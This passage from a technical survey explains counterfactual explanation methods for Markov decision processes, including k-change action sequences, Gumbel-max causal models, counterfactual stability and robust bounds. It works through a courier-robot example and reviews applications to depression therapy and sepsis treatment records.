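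The most informative example is a spacecraft that has to land between two flags. The original policy starts slowly, then drops fast and lands near the right flag, for an average return of 50. With a target return of 100, the new policy descends evenly and lands further left. With a target of 0, it falls freely and lands outside the flags. The researchers described these differences after watching the landings themselves, and didn't test whether users would notice them.

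Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, set a limit on the probability of a bad outcome and look for the closest policy that stays within it. They measure the distance between two policies by adding the number of states in which they differ, the average change over all states and the largest change in any state.

In their example, an impatient client applies for a loan. There is a 5% chance of a mistake in the form, after which this client never gets the loan. Half of the correct applications need reworking, and the client then quits with a probability of 0.7. If the client resubmits, the bank rejects the application with a probability of 0.2. The overall probability of ending up without a loan is

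0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411.

To bring this below 0.2, the method changes the client's behaviour in a single state, lowering the probability of quitting from 0.7 to 0.14. The result is 0.198. This would be odd advice to take literally, since quitting never helps the client get a loan. Never quitting would lower the result further, to 0.145, but the method stops as soon as it meets the limit. The smallest sufficient change shows where the problem lies, but isn't necessarily what the client should do.

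Unlike COUNTERPOL, this method defines its answer as the closest policy overall, and an optimisation program can prove that it has found that policy. However, the method needs a complete model with all the transition probabilities, and the optimisation problem is hard. Searches took at most about five seconds for models of two bank loan procedures and a programming test. For models built from at least half of a set of 10,000 Spotify listening sessions, every search timed out unless it was trivial or impossible. Kobialka and colleagues used randomly generated starting policies and have not yet tested the explanations on users.

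### Changing a rule or changing one episode

Changing the action a policy chooses in a state affects every visit to that state, while changing a past episode affects only that episode. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) defines a separate distance for each kind of change. The distance between two policies is the number of states in which they choose different actions, and the distance between two courses of events is the number of positions at which they differ.

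The two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose a courier makes ten deliveries in one episode, drives Fast through W each time and falls on the last. Switching to Slow in W changes the policy in one state but the episode in ten places. Conversely, the two couriers that take Long have different policies but produce identical ordinary episodes.

An edited episode can also use hindsight, for example by keeping Fast for the first nine deliveries and switching to Slow only for the tenth, when the robot fell. No policy could follow this as a rule if W looked the same each time. An edited episode is therefore suitable for asking what went wrong on a particular day, and a changed policy for deciding what to do from now on.

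Sometimes neither kind of change is enough. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) gives the example of a driver at a coffee shop who has to make deliveries with a truck parked at a depot, but has no way to get there. No sequence of actions solves the problem, so the paper's method looks for the smallest change to the task itself, such as letting the driver start at the depot.

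### Putting a number on a behaviour

COUNTERPOL needs a target return, but a user may worry about a habit that hardly affects the return. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music service that responds to 10% of requests with "The Final Countdown". Each choice may be fine by itself, so no single decision needs explaining, and an explanation of the whole policy would cover far too much.

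They propose that users first define the behaviour as a measure m(π), a number that is higher the more strongly a policy π shows the behaviour. The definition is meant to capture that a behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and concerns only certain situations or kinds of action. For a car that follows others too closely, m could be the average probability that it doesn't slow down, over a fixed set of situations with another car close ahead. For the courier, m could be the probability of Fast in W. To compute this, we only need a description of W that we can feed to the robot's policy, not a recording of the robot in W.

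A measure can also express a contrast. To ask why a car overtakes rather than staying in its lane, the user can define m as the probability of overtaking minus the probability of staying in lane. Rachum and colleagues suggest, but haven't implemented, replacing the return in COUNTERPOL with such a measure, so that the algorithm would look for the smallest change of policy that weakens the behaviour to a chosen level.

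The proposal risks giving a circular answer. If m is the probability of Fast in W, the smallest change that lowers m is to choose Fast less often in W, which doesn't explain why the courier chose Fast. The answer could be more informative for a neural network, where a change in one situation often affects others, because it might show which other choices would change too.

Choosing the situations is also difficult. Rachum and colleagues built a measure of dangerous driving from six hand-picked scenes in which the car crashed two steps later. They acknowledge that such a measure can miss slightly different forms of the same behaviour. For example, a car that always overtakes from 10 metres could score close to zero on a measure that tests for lane changes 20 metres behind another vehicle.

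## Counterfactual sequences that change at most k actions

To explain how an episode turned out, Tsirtsis and colleagues start from its recorded states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, … over T time steps. They look for the action sequence that differs from the recorded actions in at most k places and would have led to the highest return in that same episode.

The limit k keeps the explanation readable. A physician who learns that changing two of twenty treatment decisions would have changed the outcome can examine those two. If the alternative sequence differed from the recorded one at every decision, the physician couldn't tell which changes mattered.

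### Why a rollout does not answer the question

The courier's operator took Short and then Fast, and the robot fell, for a return of −12. In a rollout with Slow instead of Fast, the probability of a fall is 0.05 and the expected return is 5. But a rollout samples new randomness, so it doesn't preserve whatever made the robot slip in the recorded run, perhaps a puddle that would still have been there if the robot had driven more slowly.

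To keep the conditions of the episode, we need a structural causal model. It writes each next state as a fixed function of the state, the action and a noise variable:

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ).

The noise uₜ stands for everything that affects the step apart from the state and the action. The function g is deterministic, so the same state, action and noise always lead to the same next state. The noise is independent across steps.

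For the wet corridor, W, let u be a random number between 0 and 1, with low values for a slippery floor. If the robot falls whenever u is below 0.20 when driving Fast, and whenever u is below 0.05 when driving Slow, the model reproduces both probabilities. We can now work out what would have happened in the recorded run. The robot fell while driving Fast, so u was below 0.20, and every value in that range is equally likely. Driving Slow leads to a fall only if u was below 0.05, which is a quarter of the range. The probability of a fall is therefore 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, and the expected return is

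−1 − 3 + 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 1.

Driving Slow would still have scored much better than −12, but not as well as the rollout suggests. The same reasoning gives an answer for each thing that can happen in W.

| What happened in W | Alternative | Probability of a fall in a rollout | Probability of a fall in the recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fell | Slow | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Fast, reached the goal | Slow | 0.05 | 0 |
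| Slow, fell | Fast | 0.20 | 1 |
| Slow, reached the goal | Fast | 0.20 | 0.16 |

### Noise for more than two outcomes

One random number is enough in W because there are only two outcomes. A patient's next state may be any of dozens, and there is no obvious order in which to arrange them between 0 and 1. The order matters, as Oberst and Sontag (2019) show in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, because two arrangements can produce the same transition probabilities and still give different counterfactual answers. They propose a model that needs no order, the Gumbel-max model, and Tsirtsis and colleagues adopt it:

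sₜ₊₁ = the state s′ with the highest value of log P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) + uₜ,ₛ′.

We score each possible next state by adding a separate random number to the logarithm of its transition probability, then choose the state with the highest score. The random numbers follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which we can sample by drawing a number v uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log v). With this distribution, the probability of choosing each state is exactly its transition probability.

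To predict a counterfactual outcome, we keep the bonuses and replace the probabilities with those of the other action. When the courier drives Fast, the scores are log 0.20 plus a bonus for the fall, and log 0.80 plus a bonus for the goal. The courier fell, so the fall's bonus exceeded the goal's by at least log 4, or 1.39. Under Slow, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, so the courier falls only if the difference is at least log 19, or 2.94. With Gumbel bonuses, the fall's bonus exceeds the goal's by at least 1.39 in 20% of draws and by at least 2.94 in 5%, so the probability that the courier would also have fallen under Slow is again 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

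With more than two outcomes, we can estimate the probabilities by sampling. We draw many sets of bonuses, keep those that reproduce the recorded transition, and see where each would lead after a different action. Of 1,000 sets for the courier, about 200 would reproduce the fall under Fast, and about 50 of those would also produce a fall under Slow. A faster procedure draws only sets that fit the record. Tsirtsis and colleagues used it to draw 1,000 samples for each recorded step.

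The results are counterfactual transition probabilities, written P_τ,ₜ(s′ | s, a). Each is the probability that episode τ would have moved to s′ at time t if the state had been s and the action a. They depend on t because each step has its own noise, so driving Fast through W may be safe at one step of an episode and certain to cause a fall at another.

Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of the observed outcome i under the recorded action, and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. A different outcome j can replace i only if

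p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ,

that is, only if the change of action favours j more than it favours i. If the courier drove Fast and reached the goal, switching to Slow raises the probability of the goal and lowers that of a fall, so the robot would still have reached the goal. Oberst and Sontag prove that with two actions and two outcomes, a stable model can never turn a success into a failure when the action changes to the safer one. Every stable model therefore gives the figures in the table. With more outcomes, stable models can disagree, and data on transitions can't show which is right, which is why Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate bounds over all compatible models instead.

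### Deciding where to spend the changes

To decide which actions to change, Tsirtsis and colleagues work backwards from the end of the episode, as we did when we calculated the courier's Q-values, but also keep count of the changes. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average return that was still possible from state s with r steps to go, if at most c of the remaining actions could differ from the record. The current time step is t = T − r. If c is at least 1, h(s, r, c) is the larger of two numbers:

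- **Keep the recorded action:** R(s, aₜ) + Σ P_τ,ₜ(s′ | s, aₜ) · h(s′, r − 1, c)
- **Take the best other action a:** R(s, a) + Σ P_τ,ₜ(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

The sums run over all possible next states s′. Taking a different action uses up one change, so c falls by 1. If no changes are left, only the first option remains. When no steps remain, h is zero.

For the courier, we can treat the end of the run as a final step that adds 10 at the goal and subtracts 10 after a fall. With one change allowed, the algorithm calculates the following values.

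| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h(W, 2, 0) | Fast, which leads to the same fall: −1 − 10 | −11 |
| h(W, 2, 1) | the larger of −11 and, for Slow, −3 + 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 | 2 |
| h(S, 3, 0) | Short, with no change left: −1 − 11 | −12 |
| h(S, 3, 1) | Short, with the change saved for W: −1 + 2 | 1 |

The algorithm therefore keeps Short and changes Fast to Slow. It can't choose Long with a single change, because the next recorded action is Fast, which isn't available in the dry corridor. If we add empty steps to the end of the record so that it is long enough for the other route, the sequence Long, Forward, Forward counts as three changes and returns 7. The explanation thus depends on k. If k is 1 or 2, the explanation is that the robot should have driven more slowly, and if k is 3, it is that the robot should have taken the other route.

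For the courier robot that falls on the last of ten deliveries, the algorithm changes only the tenth action, even if k is 10. With the recorded noise, the robot would have completed the first nine deliveries at either speed, so driving Slow on those would only have lowered the total reward by 2 each time.

For n states, m actions, T time steps and at most k changes, the running time is proportional to n²mTk, because the algorithm considers every combination of state, action, time step and number of changes, and sums over n next states for each. With 20 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and no effective limit on changes, this is about 1.6 million operations, compared with 10²⁰ possible action sequences. Estimating the counterfactual probabilities took longer in practice, at about a minute per episode.

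Induction on the number of steps left shows that the algorithm finds the best average return. With one step left, the best choice is the action with the highest immediate reward, or the recorded action if no changes remain. If the values for r − 1 steps are correct, then with r steps left the next action affects the return only through the immediate reward, the probabilities of the next states and the number of changes left. The recursion compares all permitted actions using these three factors. A better plan would need a better continuation from some next state, which contradicts the assumption that the values for r − 1 steps are correct. The proof requires the noise to be independent from step to step, because otherwise earlier events in the alternative episode could provide information about later noise.

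The algorithm returns a policy for the episode, not a single sequence, because we usually can't recover the noise exactly from the record. This policy gives an action for each state, time step and number of changes already made. Running the policy with the counterfactual probabilities produces an explanation, and different runs can produce different explanations.

The paper's abstract claims that the explanation is optimal for every possible way the counterfactual episode could have gone, but the proof shows only that it is optimal on average. For example, the courier had a 0.25 probability of falling with Slow as well, in which case the alternative would have returned −14, worse than the recorded −12.

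### When the alternative leaves the record behind

The dry corridor also illustrates two weaknesses that Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) describe in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*. After an early change, the episode may reach states in which the recorded actions make little sense, as Fast would in the dry corridor. Replacing those actions uses up more of the k allowed changes.

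The more serious weakness is that the prediction can become an ordinary rollout. The record gives information about the bonuses only for states that could have come next in the recorded episode. Suppose a wheel sometimes jams in L1, so that the robot stays there instead of moving to L2. From W, the robot can only reach the goal or fall, so the record of its run through W contains no information about the bonuses for L1 or L2. The counterfactual probabilities for these states therefore equal the ordinary ones, and the user may mistake a general forecast for a statement about that particular run.

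Kazemi and colleagues define a step of the alternative as influenced by the record if it shares at least one possible next state with the recorded step at the same time. Their algorithm removes alternatives that reach a point from which they cannot return to an influenced step within a set number of steps. A smaller number keeps the alternative closer to the record.

In tests of this method, improving bad episodes required changing many actions. In a grid of 16 squares, the recorded agent had fallen into a dangerous square at time 3 of an 11-step episode. Changing up to six actions could not improve the outcome, but changing seven allowed the agent to reach the goal. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, changing at most three actions was enough to improve a mediocre episode as far as possible. Episodes that ended in catastrophe, which are probably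 the ones people most want explained, needed a much higher limit.

The strictest version can also exclude the most useful answer. In a simulated epidemic with nine healthy people and one infected, the recorded policy did nothing. Vaccinating the infected person at the first step would have stopped the outbreak with a single change, but the algorithm found this only when the researchers dropped the requirement of influence. It seems better to give this answer and tell the user that it is an ordinary forecast.

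### Invented episodes and depression therapy

Tsirtsis and colleagues first tested their algorithm on an invented process with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 time steps. The states were numbered from 0 to 19, and each state's reward equalled its number. They generated 500 episodes with a policy that took the optimal action 95% of the time and a random other action otherwise. In every episode, the alternative sequences had a higher average return than the recorded one, and the gain grew with k.

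The algorithm was almost certain to pass this test because it can always repeat the recorded actions, so its average can't be lower than the recorded return. The researchers also calculated the gains with the same causal model that they used to find the alternatives. A more useful result is that the relative gains were larger when the process involved more chance, but the number of different explanations per episode then also rose quickly with k. The researchers therefore recommend a small k for explanations meant for people.

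They then used records of cognitive behavioural therapy from a clinical trial on mild to moderate depression. They included 73 patients who had attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, taken from a questionnaire filled in at each session. The action was the therapist's choice of one of 11 themes, such as relapse prevention. The reward was 5 for the mildest level and 1 for the most severe. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities from the same records, starting by assuming that severity rarely changes by more than one level between sessions. They ruled out any combination of severity and theme that never occurred in the data, and kept the themes of the opening and closing sessions fixed.

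With up to three changes, most patients would have improved only slightly. For a fifth of them, the average return would have risen by more than 3%. A patient with moderate symptoms throughout 16 sessions has a return of 48, so a 3% gain means being one level better in one or two sessions. Allowing more changes made little difference. The optimal policy did better than three simpler ones, which changed themes at random or looked only one session ahead. Its advantage was greatest when k was small.

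The researchers suggest that most therapists had chosen almost optimally. The model may also be too coarse to detect better choices. There were at most 1,387 recorded transitions for 55 combinations of severity and theme, or about 25 for each. The state doesn't include the themes already covered, so the model treats a fourth session on a theme like the first. If the estimated effects of the themes are all similar, changing the theme can't improve the predicted outcome much, however well or badly the therapist chose.

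For one patient examined more closely, the average return would have been 9.5% higher with three changes. The suggested changes mostly fell on three sessions, the earliest of which was when the patient began to get worse after showing signs of recovery. The algorithm repeatedly replaced cognitive restructuring, in which patients examine their automatic thoughts, with behavioural activation, which encourages pleasant activities and a daily structure. In the best simulated alternative, the patient mostly avoided the relapse.

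The researchers discussed this suggestion with a clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial. She found it sensible because cognitive restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe, and therapists often use behavioural activation instead. This is encouraging, but it is one opinion on one case, which the researchers had chosen from those with large gains. She could confirm that the advice agrees with clinical practice, but not that it would have helped this patient. The therapists who made the original decisions didn't see the explanations, and the researchers propose a study with such experts as a next step.

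### States that vary continuously

Five levels of severity describe a patient crudely, since blood pressure and many other measurements vary continuously. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the method to continuous states. The available actions are still a finite list.

They use bijective causal models, in which each next state corresponds to exactly one value of the noise for a given state and action. We can therefore calculate the noise from the record instead of estimating a range. In their experiments, the model has the form

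sₜ₊₁ = m(sₜ, aₜ) + d(sₜ, aₜ) · uₜ,

where m gives the average next state and d the size of the random deviations. Neural networks learn both functions from data.

Suppose the courier uses 20 units of battery on average when driving Fast, with deviations of size 5, and 10 units when driving Slow, with deviations of size 3. In the recorded run, it drove Fast and its battery fell from 100 to 70. On average it would have fallen to 80, so the noise was u = (70 − 80) / 5 = −2. With the same noise, driving Slow would have left the battery at 100 − 10 + 3 × (−2) = 84, whereas a rollout of Slow would leave it at 90 on average.

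Each action sequence now leads to a single course of events, so the algorithm can return one sequence instead of a policy. The recorded noise also applies in every state, however far the alternative has moved from the record. Applying the noise this way keeps the alternative from reverting to a rollout, which Kazemi and colleagues criticise, but it assumes that whatever made a patient deteriorate would have had a corresponding effect on the same patient in much better health.

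Continuous states make the search harder, however. The earlier algorithm saves time because different action sequences often reach the same state, and it calculates the best continuation from that state only once. With continuous states, almost every sequence leads to a different state, so the algorithm can rarely reuse a calculation. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

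The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each step of an episode presents one number from the list. One action adds the number to a running total, and the other leaves it out. The only reward comes at the end, and it is minus the distance between the total and half the sum of the list. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the best possible return is 0, because 3 + 5 is half of 16. For 3, 5 and 9, it is −0.5. A fast method that always found the best sequence would therefore also solve the partition problem quickly.

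The construction allows every action in the episode to change. If k is instead fixed at 3, the number of sequences grows with the cube of the episode's length, so checking them all is slow but may still be feasible. With 25 actions and 12 time steps, there are about 3 million sequences.

### Searching with an optimistic estimate

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez use A*, a standard search algorithm that builds action sequences step by step, always extending the most promising one. It ranks each unfinished sequence by the sum of its rewards so far and an estimate of the highest return still possible. If the estimates are never too low, the algorithm can stop as soon as a complete sequence ranks first, because no unfinished sequence could end with a higher total reward.

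To get estimates that are never too low, the researchers assume that similar states have similar futures. In technical terms, they assume Lipschitz continuity. If two patients receive the same treatment under the same noise, the distance between their next states is at most K times the distance between their present ones. The reward can change by at most C per unit of distance. It follows that the best achievable return from time t can change by at most Lₜ per unit of distance, where

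Lₜ = C + K · Lₜ₊₁,

and L is equal to C at the last step.

The algorithm first calculates upper bounds on the outcome achievable from a limited set of anchor states, working backwards from the end of the episode. It then uses these to derive a bound for any other state. If an anchor's bound is 50 and a state lies 2 units away, with L equal to 3, then the outcome from that state can be at most 50 + 3 × 2 = 56. The algorithm does this for every anchor and uses the lowest result. The bounds are tighter when anchors are close to the states that the search will visit, so the researchers choose as anchors the recorded states and those reached by 2,000 random sequences with at most k changes.

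When K is greater than 1, the bounds quickly become loose over long episodes, and in the worst case the search takes as long as checking every sequence. The researchers therefore restricted their neural networks to keep K low, which slightly worsened the fit to the data. For episodes of 12 steps with three changes, the search was then equivalent to checking about 7,400 of the 3 million sequences.

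### Looking back at sepsis treatment

The researchers applied the method to hospital records of 15,992 patients with sepsis. Each record covers 10 to 20 four-hour periods. The state consists of 13 features, including blood pressure, urine output and the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure that is higher for sicker patients. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five doses of intravenous fluids with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The return is minus the sum of the SOFA scores.

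With up to three changes, the median improvement was 5%. For a patient with a score of 8 throughout, that is an average reduction of 0.4 points. For 176 patients, or about 1%, the model predicted an improvement of at least 15%. In one such case, the alternative gave more fluids early and later replaced some of them with vasopressors, for a predicted improvement of 19.9%. The researchers call this example anecdotal but plausible, because an earlier study had linked early fluids in septic shock to lower mortality.

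They again conclude that most treatment decisions were close to optimal, and suggest that experts review the cases with the largest predicted gains. This is a sensible use of the method, but a large predicted gain can also be a sign that the model is wrong. A search for the best alternative favours treatments whose effects the model overestimates, so the 176 cases may well include many of the model's worst mistakes.

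Hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that influence both the treatment and its outcome, are a likely source of such mistakes. The method assumes that there are none. If doctors give higher doses to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, those patients will do badly more often, and the model may treat the dose as the cause. The model also keeps mechanical ventilation as recorded in every alternative, although better treatment might have made it unnecessary. As with the therapy data, the researchers have not yet shown the results to the clinicians who made the decisions.

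### What carries over to a trained agent

Saulières lists both methods as explanations of agents' sequences, but the real episodes in both papers are records of people's decisions. The algorithms need only a record of an episode, the rewards and a causal model of the environment, so they can also look for the decisive steps in an agent's episode.

Counterfactual analysis is in some ways easier with an agent. If the agent's actions depend only on its inputs, and the record contains all of those inputs, no hidden factor can influence both the actions and the outcome. Researchers can also often test the agent in a simulator whose transition probabilities they know, so they don't have to estimate them from a few dozen patients.

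The alternative sequence repeats the recorded actions wherever it makes no change, but an agent would respond to the new situation. If we sent the courier down the dry corridor, it would choose Forward there on its own. We could instead count only departures from the agent's policy as changes, by replacing the recorded action aₜ in the recursion with π(s), the action the agent would choose in state s. With one change allowed, the courier's best alternative would then be to take Long at S, for a return of 7.

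Even so, the result can be bad advice for future runs. Suppose the trained courier starts in W, drives Slow as it should, and falls anyway. The table above shows that it would certainly have fallen with Fast too, but with a return of −11 instead of −13. The best single change for that run is therefore to drive Fast, but changing the policy to do so in W would make the robot worse.

Counting changes also works badly for agents that choose from a continuous range, such as a steering angle, because a tiny correction at every step would count as many changes and one violent swerve as a single change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the definition by Tsirtsis and colleagues, but it measures the distance between the original and counterfactual action sequences instead of counting changes, and it doesn't use a causal model.

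*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) is the closest application to trained agents so far. Lally and colleagues reverse the problem by setting a target return and searching for the fewest changes that would have reached it. Their method allows for uncertainty about both the transition probabilities and the causal model, and they use it to investigate why some reinforcement-learning policies perform poorly.

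Before any of these papers, Oberst and Sontag used counterfactual episodes to examine a trained policy, replacing all the recorded actions instead of at most k. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis under a good treatment policy, then trained a new policy on the records with blood sugar and diabetes left out. A discharge counted as 1 and a death as −1. Over 100 repetitions, the learned model predicted an average of 0.81 for the new policy, compared with 0.31 for the original one, but the new policy actually achieved −0.27.

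To find the fault, they used the model to estimate what would have happened to each patient under the new policy. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived. In one of these cases, the new policy stopped all treatment and the model predicted a quick discharge, although the full record showed dangerously low blood sugar. The counterfactual episode was useful because a reviewer with the full record could see that it was false.

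## How much the counterfactual depends on the assumed causal model

The operator's courier took Short, drove Fast in the wet corridor and fell. We estimated a 0.25 probability that it would also have fallen if it had driven Slow, but this assumes that the same puddle could make the robot fall at either speed. The transition probabilities of a fall, 0.20 at Fast and 0.05 at Slow, could be the same even if the causes differed. The robot might fall at Fast because it skids on puddles, and at Slow because it stays in the corridor long enough for someone to bump into it.

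### Same probabilities, different answers

Suppose we could repeat every trip through the corridor under identical conditions, once at each speed. Each trip would belong to one of four groups:

| | Falls with Slow | Reaches the goal with Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with Fast | x | 0.20 − x | 0.20 |
| Reaches the goal with Fast | 0.05 − x | 0.75 + x | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

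With enough data we can learn the totals, but not x, because the robot makes each trip at only one speed. Any x from 0 to 0.05 fits. Among the trips on which the robot falls with Fast, the share on which it would also fall with Slow is x/0.20. The answer to the operator's question therefore lies anywhere from 0 to 0.25, and the expected return of the alternative lies between 6 and 1. Different causal models give different values:

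| What makes the robot fall | x | Probability of a fall with Slow in the recorded run | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddles, at either speed | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Puddles with Fast, passers-by with Slow, independently | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| The same, but nobody walks there when there is a puddle | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, because even unlimited data would not determine it. The advice to drive Slow still holds here, since doing so gives a better return than the recorded −12 in all three models. But if a court asked whether the robot would have stayed upright but for its speed, the probability could be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

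Averaging over many episodes can't identify the right model either, because all three models give the same average. In the first model, the robot would have fallen with Slow in 25% of the runs in which it fell with Fast and in none of the others, so the average is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The other two models also average to 0.05. In 2025, Lally and colleagues ran this kind of check by averaging counterfactual returns over up to 100 episodes in a grid world, and found that the Gumbel-max model came close to the true average return. This shows that the calculation is unbiased, but not that its result for any single episode is right.

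### What counterfactual stability settles

With more than two outcomes, the choice of model can change which outcome we predict. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four.

| Outcome | Probability under the recorded action | Probability under the alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

We can produce these probabilities by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and drawing a random number u to pick the outcome. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the outcomes are in numerical order, u was between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the alternative action, outcome 2 occupies 0 to 0.25 and outcome 3 occupies 0.25 to 0.50, so outcome 3 would certainly have occurred. If we swap outcomes 3 and 4 in the order, the same u leads to outcome 4 instead.

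The first answer is strange, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Counterfactual stability rules this answer out, because it allows another outcome to replace the observed one only if that outcome has a higher ratio in the table. Only outcome 4 has a higher ratio than outcome 2.

Stability doesn't determine how often the replacement happens, however. In the Gumbel-max model, outcome 2 would have occurred again with probability 0.77 and outcome 4 would have replaced it with probability 0.23. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other stable model that could represent every set of probabilities, and left open whether one exists. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) proposes learning a mechanism from a wider family instead of fixing it in advance.

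For the courier, stability determines the answer, but we have to apply it to the runs that succeeded. A robot that reached the goal with Fast would also have reached it with Slow, so the group that falls only with Slow must be empty. Then 0.05 − x = 0, so x = 0.05 and the answer is 0.25.

The stability assumption therefore gives the least favourable value in the range, which is reasonable if puddles cause all the falls. But if passers-by cause the falls at low speed, the assumption is false, and no one could discover this from a record of falls and successes.

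### Influence within a window of steps

The second difficulty grows with the length of the episode. As the alternative moves further from the recorded course, the Gumbel-max prediction is more often only an ordinary forecast. Kazemi and colleagues limit this by requiring that the alternative can return, within a chosen number of steps, to a step that the record influences. The record influences a step if that step shares a possible next state with the recorded one.

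The limits in their experiments are lengths of this window, not numbers of changed actions as the previous section said. The agent in the grid of 16 squares needed a window of at least seven steps to reach the goal, while a window of three steps was enough for the mediocre sepsis episode.

The grid result is weaker than it looks because the method assumes influence, without checking for it, when the window extends to the end of the episode. In an episode of 11 steps with a window of seven, every step from time 4 onwards is exempt from the check. Out of 192 combinations of square and time, the algorithm keeps 15 with a window of six and 147 with a window of seven. The exemption probably made the goal reachable, in which case the route there is largely an ordinary forecast.

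### Bounds over all compatible models

Lally and colleagues (2025) calculate the full range of counterfactual probabilities instead of choosing one causal model. They treat each value of the noise as a lookup table that gives the next state for every state-action pair. A causal model then assigns a probability to each table, and it is compatible with the MDP if it reproduces all the transition probabilities. A computer could in principle search for the distributions that give the highest and lowest counterfactual probability, but a grid of 16 squares with four actions has 16⁶⁴ tables, or about 10⁷⁷.

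The researchers prove that this search is unnecessary. Let p be the ordinary probability of the recorded transition, and q the ordinary probability of the transition we are asking about. If the two start from different combinations of state and action, and we assume nothing else about the causal model, then

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, q / p).

For the courier, p is 0.20 and q is 0.05, which again gives a range from 0 to 0.25. The formula also shows why unlikely events are hard to analyse. If p is close to 1, both bounds are close to q, but if p is 0.20 and q is 0.50, the range runs from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. This is a problem because the episodes that most need explaining are often accidents, which tend to be unlikely.

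The formula also applies to the problem of influence. Suppose the robot's wheel jams in L1 with probability 0.10, and we ask whether it would have jammed there when the recorded courier fell in W. The two steps share no possible next state, so the Gumbel-max answer is the ordinary probability, 0.10, while the bounds run from 0 to 0.50. If damp weather causes both puddles and jams, a jam was more likely than usual during that run. The record seems uninformative only because the noise is independent across next states in the Gumbel-max model.

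Such wide ranges multiply over several steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. One is stability. The other is counterfactual monotonicity, which has two parts:

- The observed outcome can't be less likely in the counterfactual than it ordinarily is.
- An outcome that could have occurred in the recorded step, but didn't, can't be more likely than it ordinarily is.

The researchers motivate the second part with a small example. A recorded step could have led to states A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it led to B. The alternative step leads to A with a probability of 0.4 and to C with a probability of 0.6. In the Gumbel-max model, the counterfactual probability of C rises from 0.6 to 0.65, even though C could have occurred in the recorded step but didn't. Monotonicity rules out this increase. But since neither A nor C may become more likely, both must keep their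 ordinary probabilities, so the record has no effect on this step. Whether that is more sensible than 0.65 is a matter of intuition, and the researchers allow users to drop the monotonicity assumption.

The researchers impose both conditions only on the transition that occurred. For the courier's fall, this gives a range from 0.05 to 0.25 instead of a single value. In the example with four outcomes, the probability that outcome 2 would have occurred again is between 0.5 and 1.

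The two assumptions narrow the bounds surprisingly little. They reduced the average width from 0.65 to 0.55 in the more random of two grid worlds, and only from 0.140 to 0.138 in the sepsis simulation. Lally and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions aren't too restrictive. It also means that accepting the assumptions leaves most of the uncertainty about the causal model unresolved.

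To choose actions under this uncertainty, the researchers look for the policy with the best worst case. Over 100 recorded episodes of simulated sepsis treatment, their policies had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for policies chosen with the Gumbel-max model. Their policies also did better in the four other tests. A method that maximises the worst case should do better on this measure, so only the size of the gap is informative. On average over sampled models, the Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better, for example in a sepsis episode that had ended in catastrophe. The bounds are 4 to 251 times faster to calculate because they require no sampling.

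### Changes that work in every compatible model

These bounds still require known transition probabilities. Lally and colleagues (2026) also handle probabilities estimated from a limited number of episodes. They replace each probability with a confidence interval and widen the counterfactual bounds to cover every set of probabilities within the intervals. If the intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

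Suppose we know only that the courier falls with a probability between 0.15 and 0.25 when driving Fast, and between 0.03 and 0.08 when driving Slow. The probability that it would also have fallen in the recorded run if it had driven Slow could then be as high as 0.08/0.15 = 0.53, and the expected return of the alternative could be as low as −4.7.

The user sets a target return, and the method looks for a minimal robust intervention. This is a policy for the recorded episode that reaches the target on average in every model within the bounds, and does so with as few changed actions as possible. The algorithm that finds it, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the end of the episode:

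V(s, t, k) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′) · [R(s, a) + V(s′, t + 1, k′)].

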